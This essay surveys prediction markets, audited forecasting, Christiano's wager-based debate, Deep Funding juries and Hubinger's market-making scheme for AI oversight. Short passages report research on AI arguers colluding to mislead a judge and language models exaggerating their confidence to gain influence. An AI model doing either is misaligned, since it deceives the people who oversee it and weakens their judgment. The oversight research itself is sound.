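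Christiano conceded that the scheme gives attackers a reason to post large amounts of harmless but low-quality material, though he thought a determined attacker with unlimited convincing accounts could ruin any forum. He thought the practical remedy was to limit new accounts, for example by relying on existing friendships or charging outsiders a small fee to join.

Wei Dai, a researcher who also writes about AI safety, noticed that Buterin had described a similar idea in 2015 and suggested combining the two. Users would vote to express their own opinions and could separately bet on the moderators' decisions. A model trained on the votes would set the opening odds. The forum could then pay less in subsidies, because it would only need bettors to correct the model's mistakes. Moderators would review the comments with the most disagreement, either between the model and the bettors or among the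 bettors. Commenters would also have to bet on their own comments, which would make the flooding attack more expensive.

Another participant in that discussion saw no theoretical lower limit on how often the moderator must decide. The moderator might charge a lot for each decision but make very few. He would still have to make some, to show bettors how he thinks and to move money from bad predictors to good ones. The participant thought the market could cope with people who spend money to influence it, but found it harder to answer the worry that people with influence over the moderators could profit by betting on their decisions.

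### A predictor that supplies its own training questions

Christiano uses the same idea of frequent prediction and occasional checking to approximate *J*, Hugh's considered judgment. He assumes a powerful program, Predict, which reads a sequence of observations and predicts the next one. The program keeps a log, *L*, of past questions, each followed by the answer Hugh gave after working on it. To estimate *J*'s answer to a new question, it adds the question to the log and predicts what comes next.

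In 99% of cases that is all that happens. In the other 1%, Hugh spends a few days answering a training question, consulting *J* when he wants to, and his answer goes into the log. If Predict is perfect, its answer always matches the one Hugh would write, so *J* = *R*[*J*].

If the training questions are random computer files, nearly all of them are meaningless, so a program that answers 99.999% of them correctly could still be wrong about every question that makes sense. Also, if Hugh flips 100,000 coins and they happen to spell out a sensible question about scientific method, he could reasonably suspect that something strange is going on and answer differently than he would have if someone had simply asked.

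Christiano's solution is to have Predict supply the training questions, using a marker in the log to show what kind of prediction comes next:

1. After the marker 1, Predict guesses what question will come next. This guess becomes the training question.
2. Hugh works on it for a few days and asks *J* whatever he likes along the way.
3. The question goes into the log after the marker 0, followed by Hugh's answer. Predict learns from these entries how to answer questions.
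4. One of the questions Hugh asked *J* along the way, picked at random, goes into the log after the marker 1. Predict learns from these entries what questions people ask.

If Predict guesses well, the training questions resemble the ones *J* actually has to answer. Rare kinds of questions will still be rare in training, however important they are. Hugh might ask only once in his life whether to give away half his fortune, and the predictor would get little training on questions like that.

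The 1% rate also limits how much help Hugh can use. Suppose his calls to *J* during training can trigger more training. If he makes 50 calls per session, each session leads to half of another on average, which doubles his total work. At 100 calls, each session leads to one more on average, and his expected total work is infinite.

### Choosing the best of many options

Hugh often needs to pick one proposal out of many, which is a different task from judging each one separately. Hanson designed a market for this after hearing someone complain that prediction markets produce estimates without explanations. He reasoned that people could submit explanations and bet on which one a good judge would prefer. He thought the same method would work for choosing the best of almost anything.

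Anyone may submit a candidate by posting a bond, and whoever submits the winner gets a prize. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a given candidate wins. The prices add up to $1, counting a contract on the possibility that nobody has submitted the winner yet. After the deadline, the principal can take the candidate with the highest price.

To settle the bets, the organiser picks a random moment in a final period and draws two candidates, each with a probability equal to its price at that moment. The same candidate may be drawn twice. The judge picks a winner from the two, so only one judgment is needed however many candidates there are. Anyone with an earlier submission may then claim that the winner copied it, but they lose a bond if the claim fails. With a $500 bond and a $10,000 prize, false claims lose money on average if fewer than about one in twenty succeed.

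The random draw gives a surprising amount of influence to a judge who is only fairly reliable. Suppose there are two candidates, the price of the better one is *p*, and the judge prefers it with probability *r*. It wins if it comes up twice, or if it comes up once and the judge prefers it, so its chance of winning is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*r* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*r* − 1).

This is more than *p* whenever *r* is above one half. If the price is 50 cents and the judge is right 80% of the time, the contract is worth 65 cents, so traders buy it and the price rises. Once the price reaches 65 cents, the contract is worth about 79 cents, so they keep buying until the price approaches $1.

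The same arithmetic applies to the judge's weaknesses. If he prefers a smooth but misleading explanation 60% of the time, traders will push its price towards $1 too. One of Hanson's readers worried that traders would look for the most satisfying explanation instead of the most accurate or informative one. The reader thought that keeping the judge's identity secret might help, but that traders could still exploit biases most people share. The reply in the comments was that the explanations people already give each other have the same problem. That is true, but people don't usually have traders searching for the most satisfying one.

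Another reader asked why the judge shouldn't just compare the two candidates with the highest prices. The reply was that this would give people more reason to manipulate the prices. A third commenter noted that the market closely resembles a method of training AI systems on human comparisons. The commenter added that AI safety will, in the long run, need mechanisms for questions that no trusted judge can answer, while this market always needs a judge.

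Relying on a judge also lets Hugh check forecasts about proposals he rejected, which betting on outcomes does not. If he funds five proposals out of a hundred, he will eventually see how those five turn out, but nobody can observe what the other 95 would have achieved. A forecaster who wants to block a rival's proposal could predict that it will fail, and if Hugh believes her and rejects it, no outcome will prove her wrong. But Hugh can spend five hours studying a rejected proposal and decide whether he should have approved it. He can therefore draw his audits from all hundred, so the forecaster risks losing money on every one. He also gets his answer within hours, whereas a forest might take decades to show results.

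### Tests of predicting slow judgments

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested whether quick judgments could help predict slow ones. Slow judgments are hard to collect in large numbers, so they hoped to train a model mostly on quick ones. They gave volunteers two kinds of questions. In one, people estimated which of two quantities was larger without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether statements by American politicians were true, and could search the web.

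For the estimates, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise it, and then three more. For the political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people and used several algorithms to predict slow judgments they had held back. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better.

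| Prediction method | Political statements | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm, trained with all the other slow judgments | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best algorithm, trained with 97% of slow judgments removed | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Always predict the correct answer with certainty | 0.242 | 0.216 |

With very few slow judgments, the best algorithms kept about two-thirds of their advantage over always guessing 50%. The last row shows that the true answers predict people's judgments poorly, because people were often unsure or wrong.

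But Evans and colleagues considered their dataset a failure. The slow judgments were too similar to the quick ones, so the algorithms could learn little about how further thought changes a judgment. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the algorithms also couldn't learn much from the questions themselves. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks on which more work steadily improves the answer. Hugh's grants would probably qualify, but each verdict takes him five hours, so a large dataset would take a great deal of his time.

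Ozzie Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, proposed using forecasts to extend any expensive evaluation, such as rating research papers or estimating the value of a project. *Part 2 Amplifying Generalist Research via Forecasting* describes a trial in which the evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of European industrialisation, *The Unbound Prometheus*, and added one about the reliability of the whole book. Forecasters predicted her conclusions without knowing which claims she would later check. One group came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting, and the other from a website for paid online workers. The organisers chose her partly because forecasters could learn from the many evaluations she had already published. A new assessor, or one who keeps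 her reasoning private, would be harder to predict.

Gooen also noticed a conflict between forecasters and the people who employ them. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, he argues that forecasters should prefer an evaluator who uses only the information the forecasters already have. If the evaluator learns something new, their forecasts are just as good on average, but their payments become more random. Suppose everyone gives the forest purchase a 60% chance of approval, and Hugh then commissions a land survey that settles the matter, so he approves or rejects the purchase for a reason no forecaster could have known. Forecasters would prefer him to skip the survey, but learning such things is a large part of why he audits.

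Forecasting also works badly when outcomes are hard to predict from the available evidence. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results Round 2 Opportunity* describes a contest to predict whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. In the first round, every team of AI builders did better than random scores but worse than giving every finding the same score.

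Models have done better at predicting where donors send money. In 2025 the grant platform Gitcoin ran a contest to predict how a funding round would divide $1.5 million among its projects. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that 11 teams entered within 36 hours and that the best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guesses. Useful predictors included how many people had donated to a project before and how much each had given. But the models were predicting popularity rather than careful verdicts, and every result became public, so the contest did not test auditing a sample.

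### Deep Funding

The largest recent use of audits is Deep Funding, which distributes money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. Buterin provided the idea and much of the early money. A jury judges a few of the thousands of projects, and competing models predict how it would judge all of them. *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment* compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but time to grade only 100. Several AI models grade all of them without knowing which ones she graded, and she uses the model whose grades best match hers.

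Jurors compare two projects at a time and say which is more valuable and by how much. In a trial in late 2025, about 700 such comparisons among 45 projects settled both a contest between models and a prediction market. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that the contest had 30 entries and that traders staked over $10,000 in the market. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three had small losses. This is weak evidence that their forecasts were good, though the organisers took it as good news. The organisers had put about $44,000 into the market so that people could trade, and they got back about $38,000. Traders as a group could therefore profit from the organisers' losses.

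The next round was to distribute $350,000 among 98 projects and their dependencies. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a market in which traders don't have to tie up money on every project, which Doug's bettors must do. Suppose the jury will decide, for 10 of the 98 projects, how much of the project's value is its own work and how much belongs to the software it builds on. A trader pays $1 for a set of 98 tokens, one per project. After the jury has decided, the tokens of the ten judged projects pay 10 cents each and the others pay nothing, so the set always pays $1. Before the ten projects are drawn, each token is worth about one cent. The token of a judged project therefore pays about ten times that price, which is roughly the inverse of the audit rate, as in Hugh's payment of *S*/*a*.

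A trader can then split each token into an UP part and a DOWN part. If the jury decides that 80% of a project's value is its own work, the UP part gets 80% of the payment and the DOWN part gets 20%. A project that bids up its own UP price to 100% will lose money if the jury chooses it.

These tokens give accurate prices only if the jury's choice of projects is unrelated to its answers, which Yeung and colleagues explicitly assume. But they also propose letting people pay to have a project evaluated and sending the jury to projects whose prices move sharply, which should discourage manipulation. People will tend to pay for evaluations when they think a price is wrong, though, so the jury will see an unrepresentative sample of projects.

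They also worry that traders will predict the jurors' biases as well as the projects' value. They suggest hiding who the jurors are during trading, so traders can't anticipate their particular biases. This may work for individual jurors' preferences, but traders can still guess biases that most Ethereum developers share.

*Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of Ethereum's main projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time. For more varied projects further down the chain of dependencies, they agreed 89% of the time. The 63% figure comes from only 60 pairs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 75%. If jurors agree with each other only slightly more often than chance, a forecaster can't predict a juror's choice much better than chance.

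The analysis also found little sign that jurors who took longer made better decisions, and suggested asking them for more and faster ones. But the typical juror spent only 2.8 minutes on a pair of main projects and 1.3 minutes on the others, including the time needed to type a reason, so the result doesn't show what Hugh's five hours of study would change. Nobody knew the right answers either, so the analysis could only compare the jurors' choices with each other.

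Jurors had particular trouble saying how much more valuable one project was than another. Allan Niemerg, in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, found that they typically chose a factor of 5, although the ratios that best fitted all their comparisons together were typically 1.8. One juror, who had no way of seeing the effect on funding, rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as the development tool Remix, which helped give Solidity about a quarter of all the funding.

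Someone also has to choose the formula that turns these comparisons into shares of the money. David Gasquez, in notes also titled *Deep Funding*, reports that this choice greatly affects both the projects and the forecasters. In the pilot, one formula gave the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum 30%, a share that jurors thought unreasonable. Gasquez, whose model won the earlier Gitcoin contest, also complains that trading early in the market matters more than having a good model, and that there is no agreed way to tell whether Deep Funding works. He asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects according to the jurors' comparisons.

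Forecasters have an incentive to predict the formula's output, whether or not it reflects what the jurors think. One contestant, duemelin, wrote in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that the model relied on the contest's data and scoring formula instead of guessing at the jurors' thoughts. In the later round, models also had to predict much further from the evidence. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* noted that 80 of the 98 main projects had no jury judgments about their dependencies, so the model had to rely on what it learned from the other 18.

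The $350,000 round was still open when the organisers reported on it, and model builders had made $1,500 worth of trades. One percentage point of the funding is worth $3,500 to a project. Another of Gasquez's concerns is that, in such a small market, a project might find it worthwhile to push up its own price just before the end and accept the trading loss. The organisers also had a committee of three choose which jury judgments would count, favouring well-argued ones. This may improve the judgments, but traders have to predict the committee as well as the jury.

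Niemerg built the jurors' new interface for this round. For each comparison, it showed them a short AI-written summary of both projects and an AI model's suggestion of which was more valuable and by how much. The jurors liked the summaries. The suggestions came largely from Gasquez's estimates of project value, and the AI model had instructions to depart from those estimates less than 10% of the time. A forecaster whose predictions resembled Gasquez's might therefore do well partly because jurors had seen suggestions based on those estimates.

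Getting people to serve on the jury mattered more than money or design. The new interface attracted about 50 people, of whom roughly 20 finished. Most of the data came from personal requests, and the best came from sessions in which an organiser talked through the questions with a software maintainer. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation and recommended that a project receive money only after someone associated with it has completed the evaluation. This would bring in people who know the software well, but each would have their own project in the competition.

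## Bets between disputing parties

Hugh audits forecasts at random, whether or not anyone doubts them. If his advisers agree about 90 of every 100 grants, he still spends most of his study time on those 90. In Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), the people who disagree choose the cases for audit and pay for them. The assessor, Judy, hears an argument only when two parties bet enough money on conflicting predictions of her verdict to pay for her time.

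### How Judy makes a sure profit

In Christiano's example, Alice tries to convince Judy that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, and Bob tries to convince her that it would not. Judy could judge the matter herself if she thought about it for long enough. To save time, she asks whether each of them would bet $100 at even odds that she would side with them after hearing both. If one declines, she can treat the case as settled. If both accept, she hears them out, and the one she agrees with wins the bet. Because the bet is on what Judy will believe, Alice should decline if she expects Judy to side with Bob, even if Alice is right about the minimum wage.

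Judy learns more from the odds they will accept. Suppose each will bet at two to one, risking $2 to win $1, which makes sense for anyone at least two-thirds sure of winning. They can't both have a two-thirds chance, so Judy takes both bets. She collects $2 from the person she sides against and pays $1 to the other, so she ends up $1 ahead either way. This guaranteed profit is called *arbitrage*. It is the same whoever wins, so it gives her no reason to favour either side, though she earns more when people disagree about what she will think.

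In general, suppose Alice will pay up to *a* dollars for a contract that pays $1 if she wins, and Bob will pay up to *b* dollars for one that pays $1 if he wins. Judy sells both at those prices and makes *a* + *b* − 1 dollars per dollar of payout. At two-to-one odds, both prices are two-thirds of a dollar, so Judy makes a third of a dollar per dollar of payout, or $1 on a payout of $3.

At small stakes there is always a gap, because each party would pay something for the chance to persuade Judy. Christiano notes that Alice would probably bet ten cents against one cent whatever she believed. Judy therefore raises the stakes. Suppose a hearing is worth $50 to each party, Judy's time for it is worth $1,000, and neither party minds risk. The table compares a case where both parties think Alice has a 40% chance of winning with one where each party thinks its own chance is 60%.

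| Payout to the winner | Prices per dollar if they agree | Judy's profit | Prices per dollar if they disagree | Judy's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Alice 65¢, Bob 85¢ | $100 | 85¢ each | $140 |
| $1,000 | Alice 45¢, Bob 65¢ | $100 | 65¢ each | $300 |
| $4,500 | Alice 41¢, Bob 61¢ | $100 | 61¢ each | $1,000 |

When the parties agree on the odds, Judy can never make more than the $100 that the hearing is worth to them. Their prices approach 40 and 60 cents, so she stops and concludes, without hearing the case, that there is about a 40% chance she would side with Alice. When the parties disagree, her profit grows with the stakes. At a payout of $4,500, each party risks $2,750 to win $1,750, and Judy's profit covers her time, so she takes both bets and hears the case.

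### Disputes inside disputes

So far Judy has saved at most one hearing, but she can save much more if the parties also bet on the parts of an argument. Alice might submit a short report on what to infer from a certain study, and Bob might reply that the analysis is so flawed that Judy should ignore it. They then bet on which statement Judy would find more helpful as a summary within the original argument. If their odds meet, she uses those odds when she considers the minimum wage. If a gap remains, she collects the profit and hears this smaller dispute. Anyone can make a claim at any time, and a dispute over one sub-claim can lead to disputes over others, which the parties settle the same way. Judy thus learns what she would have believed about many statements if she had checked them, including some too complicated for her to check directly.

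In Christiano's example, two experts, Alice and Bob, argue about how many trees there are in North America in front of a judge who knows nothing about the subject. Suppose Bob overstates the total by a third to mislead her. Alice asks for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. Bob's figures have to add up to his total, so he must overstate at least one country's by at least a third. Alice disputes that figure, and they divide the country again, for example into the land east and west of the Mississippi. The three countries cover about 22 million square kilometres, so about 31 halvings bring the dispute down to a single hectare, where somebody can count the trees. Knowing this, Bob should be unwilling to bet much on his original total.

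Blockchain engineers use the same method to settle disputes about computations. In *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a network used by AI agents, the disputants repeatedly halve the record of a computation until they narrow their disagreement to a single step, which the network then checks. A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. The Arbitrum network has run a dispute system called BoLD since February 2025, and *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party would have to post at most about 60 transactions.

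Trees and computer programs are easy cases because the parts determine the whole by an exact rule, but Judy has no such rule for combining studies of the minimum wage. Alice and Bob might agree about every study and still disagree about what the studies imply together, and dividing that dispute may not make it any smaller. Even for trees, Christiano expects honest experts to combine several methods of estimation and to disagree about probabilities.

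### Fixing what a claim means

People who have bet on a claim have a reason to reinterpret it. Christiano's rule is that Judy may use facts she learns during the argument, but must read each claim as she would have read it at the start. Suppose Bob says that the ellipsoid algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems, is efficient, and Alice disagrees. Bob can't win by explaining that "efficient" is a technical term meaning that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, unless Judy would already have read it that way, because he could have stated that meaning in his original claim. Alice could also offer a more accurate wording as a counterclaim, since the parties can bet on which of two wordings better reflects the situation.

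The outcome of a bet can depend on the meaning of one word, as happened in a dispute on the betting site Polymarket. To settle a question there, someone posts a deposit and states the outcome. That statement stands unless another person challenges it and posts a deposit too. If the dispute continues, holders of tokens from a system called UMA vote. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025, in which people traded over $200 million. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. The vote went to "No", and many traders were furious.

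Christiano's rule would have told the voters to ask how they understood "suit" when the market opened. This would have excluded definitions that traders found later, but a voter who had never wondered whether a suit needs matching pieces might have had no answer. More careful wording might not prevent many such disputes either. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to a dispute, and asked whether each had been disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports.

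### Betting with minutes of attention

For long arguments, Christiano suggests replacing dollars with *attention points*, each worth about a minute of Judy's time. Suppose she sets aside ten hours and gives Alice and Bob 300 points each. They disagree on a sub-claim, and each stakes 60 points to win 30. The loser's 60 points are split equally between the winner and Judy, who can spend up to half an hour hearing the dispute. The loser now has 240 points and the winner has 330, so the total falls from 600 to 570. If Judy never spends more minutes on a dispute than the points she keeps from it, she stays within the ten hours. A party with no points left can't make further claims, so Bob can lose only five such bets.

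Betting with points lets luck affect the parties' totals. If they bet on *N* similar claims, wins and losses partly cancel, and luck typically moves the totals by about √*N* times a single stake. Christiano therefore suggests limiting each stake to about 1/√*N* of the pool. With 100 claims and 600 points, the limit is 60 points. Stakes at this limit add up to 6,000 points over all the claims, ten times the time Judy has set aside. They can exceed her time because she hears only a few of the claims.

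Even at that limit, luck typically shifts 600 points, which is the entire pool. Stakes of 6 points would make luck nearly harmless, but the claims would then total only 600 points, and Judy would gain nothing over hearing them all. Having more claims eases this tradeoff. With 10,000 claims, stakes of a thousandth of the pool still add up to ten times the pool, while luck typically shifts only a tenth of the pool.

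The saving multiplies when claims depend on further claims. If each of the 100 claims has its own argument with 100 sub-claims, and so on for three levels, Judy's ten hours could cover claims that would take 10,000 hours to hear. Christiano says the gap can grow exponentially because each level adds another tenfold gain. The saving depends on the parties settling nearly all of their disputes without Judy.

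Someone also has to enforce the limit on stakes. In the standard wagering mechanism, a participant who doesn't mind risk does best to stake either nothing or as much as the rules allow. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) fix this by charging each participant an amount that grows with the square of her stake. A participant's best stake is then proportional to how much better she expects to do than the others. They tested this with language models answering questions with known answers. With a similar charge, Judy could also treat the size of an arguer's stake as a sign of how much the arguer thinks she knows.

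### Settling without Judy

Alice and Bob have a good reason to resolve a dispute before it reaches Judy, who would judge it. *If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%*, a forum post, works out a fair bet on an event that Alice gives a 20% chance and Bob gives 40%. Alice stakes $100 against Bob's $42.86, and each expects to gain $14.29. If the event is that Judy sides with Bob, and they have to bet with her instead of each other, she can charge Alice up to $114.29 and Bob up to $57.14 for a bet that pays the winner $142.86. At those prices she makes $28.57, the whole amount they expected to gain between them.

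Since Judy takes the gains from a disagreement, both parties do better if the one who is mistaken finds out first. Christiano suggests that they could do more research, consult an expert, pay for Judy's opinion on one key point, or talk to her friends. A language model might serve as a cheap expert. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputes that UMA's voters had settled, and the best model agreed with the final result in 232. They told the models to use only information from before the vote but let them search the web, so some models may have seen the result.

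The parties can agree and still be wrong. *TRACE* (2026), a design for AI agents whose decisions people can audit, starts a debate only when a warning flag, the stakes and the budget together justify it, which resembles Judy's rule for hearing cases. But *TRACE* requires an outside standard, such as a judge or a formal checker, to settle the verdict even if the debaters agree, whereas Judy would accept their shared odds. *TRACE* cites theoretical results showing that people can reach a consensus through discussion without it reflecting everything they privately know.

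### Nerves and wealth

Christiano's readers doubted that people would bet at odds that matched their beliefs. One of them, Sebastian Marshall, wrote that even if he were 99% sure of a claim, he wouldn't risk $80 to win $1. He would expect to gain 19 cents. But someone's willingness to take the other side would suggest he had made a mistake, and if that lowered his confidence to 98%, he would expect to lose 62 cents. Luo and colleagues point out that the standard mechanism guarantees honest reports only if participants don't change their minds when they see other people's reports. In Christiano's scheme, changing their minds is useful because it brings the odds together. But Judy can't tell whether the odds met because someone learned something or because someone became afraid to bet.

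Ordinary risk aversion has the same effect. Suppose again that each party expects to win with 60% probability, and that each has $10,000 and cares equally about each doubling of their wealth. Leaving aside the $50 that a hearing is worth to them, Judy can make at most about $400, at a payout of around $4,000, which is less than the $1,000 she needs. Raising the payout further reduces her profit. Once the parties have to stake about $3,900 each, both insist on even odds, which leaves her no profit even though each still expects to win with 60% probability.

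cousin_it objected that the odds would depend on who was richer, and in cases like this they do. If Bob has $100,000 and Alice still has $10,000, their odds meet at about a 58% chance for Bob, even though their opinions mirror each other exactly. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as one of them can tolerate a risk equal to the value of Judy's time. If the people who share a view can't cover that risk even together, he thinks Judy is stuck unless she risks her own attention by handing out minutes of it.

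Equal allotments of minutes would remove the advantage of wealth, but Judy would have to decide who gets one. If everyone who turns up gets one, Bob can collect ten by using ten names. Blockchain dispute systems face a similar problem, where a rich attacker exhausts the defenders by starting many disputes under different identities. Cartesi, which builds such a system, calls this a "proof-of-whale attack". It requires a deposit at each level of a dispute, but acknowledges that large deposits keep poorer people out. Arbitrum proposed challenge deposits of 1,110 ether, which challengers can pool their money to cover.

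### Errors that nobody disputes

Judy hears only disagreements, so she learns nothing about claims that every party gets wrong. Sometimes the parties mislead her deliberately. If Alice and Bob both quote the same false odds, Judy can't distinguish this from honest agreement. cousin_it worried that they could cooperate to mislead her on anything more complicated than a yes-or-no question, and found this especially frightening if they were AI systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) identifies the same danger in debates between AI systems.

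Christiano answered that the scheme works if at least one expert argues for the truth, and that it relies on some experts wanting to argue for it because it is true. He added that yes-or-no questions aren't safe either if both experts want the same wrong answer. Marshall had suggested opening the betting to anyone whose confidence in a fact or an inference differed from the arguers'. That would make collusion harder, since Alice and Bob would also have to win over every informed outsider.

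Honest arguers can also share a mistake. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of small language models choose between a right and a wrong answer. Errors had a correlation of 0.70 between copies of the same model, which made ten copies about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different model families, the correlation was 0.40. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies that each get 30% of questions wrong. At a correlation of 0.70, Bob makes the same mistake on about 79% of the questions Alice gets wrong, so Judy would see them disagree about only 21% of Alice's errors. They would disagree about 42% if they came from different families, and 70% if their errors were independent. The questions came from a set designed around common misconceptions, so the correlations may be lower elsewhere.

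Even an error that someone could catch may go unnoticed. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of the outcomes proposed to UMA. Wen and colleagues counted 558 disputed events among Polymarket's 140,582. Such low rates could mean that nearly all the proposed outcomes are correct or that few people check them. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that such systems depend on at least one honest and diligent watcher, and proposes testing the watchers at random. Judy could measure more directly how many errors everyone misses by auditing a random sample of undisputed claims.

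### What people have tried

Christiano thought the scheme was simple enough to build and hoped people would eventually see "how it works and why it fails". Nobody seems to have published an implementation or test of it, but several systems and experiments share parts of it.

The closest working system is Reality.eth, a service for answering questions on Ethereum. According to Realitio's *White paper*, anyone can answer a question by posting a deposit, and each further answer requires at least double the previous deposit. If nobody responds before a deadline, the latest answer becomes final. Apart from any reward for answering, someone who contradicts the first answer risks two dollars to win one, as in Christiano's example. Anyone can also pay an arbitrator to decide, so users are ultimately betting on what the arbitrator would say. The service works badly for questions with many plausible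 answers. People may hesitate to correct an obviously wrong answer, because the system might settle on a different correction and they would lose their deposit. Counting trees would raise the same problem if the parties had to name exact figures instead of betting on which of two was better.

A human example is the debate between Saar Wilf, of the forecasting project Rootclaim, and Peter Miller over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Wilf argued that it did, and Miller argued for a natural origin. Each staked $100,000 on the verdict of two judges, and Miller won in early 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* reports that the contestants also paid each judge $5,000. If they split those fees evenly, each had to be at least 52.5% sure of winning to expect to break even.

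Judy must estimate how long a hearing will take before she can tell whether a profit covers her time, and the debate also shows how hard that is. The three sessions came to at most 18 hours, but the judges worked for about 100, so they earned about $50 an hour. Christiano suggested that Judy could guess, or that the parties could bet on how long she would take or on whether she would agree with them after a given amount of effort. He didn't know which would work best. Her estimate shouldn't include time for disputes over sub-claims, since the parties pay for those separately.

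Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that judges who couldn't decide between two figures settled on something like an average, which rewarded Miller for giving extreme ones. In Christiano's scheme, Wilf could have challenged any of those figures separately, and Miller would have had to bet on it or let Wilf's figure stand. This would help only if the judges could tell which figure was better after studying them.

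Another wager was on how a panel's opinions would change. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten accepted a bet on whether two more years of evidence would lead polls of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, to favour a laboratory origin. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, the polls did not, and he won $250,000. He kept the terms secret in the meantime to avoid biasing the result. The terms can't be kept secret from Judy, because she takes the bets.

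AI arguers might disagree far too often. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten language models, which privately stated their chances of winning after each speech. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides ended up putting their chances above 75%. College debaters are overconfident too, with an average of about 65%. If models would really pay prices matching their final estimates, Judy would collect about $1.67 for each dollar she paid out, nearly every dispute would qualify for a hearing, and the arguers would soon run out of points. Prasad and Nguyen also found that AI judges sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate, so bets on such a judge's verdict would depend partly on chance.

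But the models had nothing at stake when they stated those chances, and they never learned who had won. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave three models a million imaginary coins each to bet on whether other models would answer mathematics questions correctly, and told them the results after every 25 questions. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right 98.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for bets of up to 1,000. Over four rounds, the betting models' accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for models that made predictions without betting. The experiment was small and every question had a known answer. Still, the result fits Christiano's expectation that his scheme would work best for people who often argue about similar topics, since they would see how their earlier bets turned out.

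AI systems may also overstate their confidence when they benefit from doing so. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models exaggerated their confidence when this gave them more influence over a joint decision. Payments based on audits substantially reduced the exaggeration when the models had help calculating what each report would earn them. The theoretical guarantees for one of these payment schemes assume that participants are indifferent to risk and care only about the current round, and they don't cover collusion or benefits from outside the scheme. Alice and Bob could benefit from outside the scheme because both care what Judy does about the minimum wage.

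## A market maker and a persuader trained together

Alice and Bob each want Judy to reach a particular conclusion, and if both have made the same mistake, neither will point it out. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training an arguer that takes no side. One AI model predicts what a person will conclude, and the arguer, a second model, earns a reward for any argument that changes the prediction in either direction. This rewards it for finding a fact that everyone has overlooked, because the prediction hasn't allowed for it.

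### The training loop

Hubinger calls the predictor M and the persuader Adv. Suppose the person is Hugh and the question is whether to approve the forest purchase. Training on this question goes as follows:

1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability that Hugh will finally give to "yes".
2. Adv, which can consult M, writes an argument meant to change this prediction as much as possible.
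3. The argument goes into the record, and M predicts again. These steps repeat until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
4. Hugh reads all the arguments and states his final probability.
5. The training program adjusts each model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it did in each round.

After training, the developers discard Adv and give Hugh only M. He asks a question and gets M's first prediction, with no arguments to read. As with the predictor that approximates his considered judgment, he does his careful thinking during training, but here Adv shows him arguments he might never have found.

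Let *p* be M's prediction in some round and *f* Hugh's final probability. M's loss for that round is

−*f* log *p* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*).

This is smallest when *p* = *f*. If Hugh ends at 70%, M's loss is 0.61 for predicting 70%, 0.69 for predicting 50% and 0.76 for predicting 90%. When M can't predict exactly where Hugh will end up, its best prediction is his average final probability. A prediction of 50% could therefore mean that Hugh will remain undecided, or that he is equally likely to become certain of either answer.

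Adv's loss depends on M's next prediction, *p*′:

−|*p*′ − *p*|.

Because of the minus sign, a bigger change means a lower loss. In the last round, Hugh's final probability can replace *p*′.

Suppose M starts at 60% for the forest. Adv writes that a dam planned upstream will flood the land, and M drops to 15%. In the next round Adv writes that the government cancelled the dam last year, and M rises to 55%. Adv finds nothing else that changes M's prediction, and Hugh reads both arguments and settles on 55%. Adv has earned 0.45 for the first argument and 0.40 for the second. M's loss was 1.12 when it predicted 15%, compared with 0.69 at the start. M therefore learns to react less to news of a dam that may not go ahead, and the same argument will then earn Adv less.

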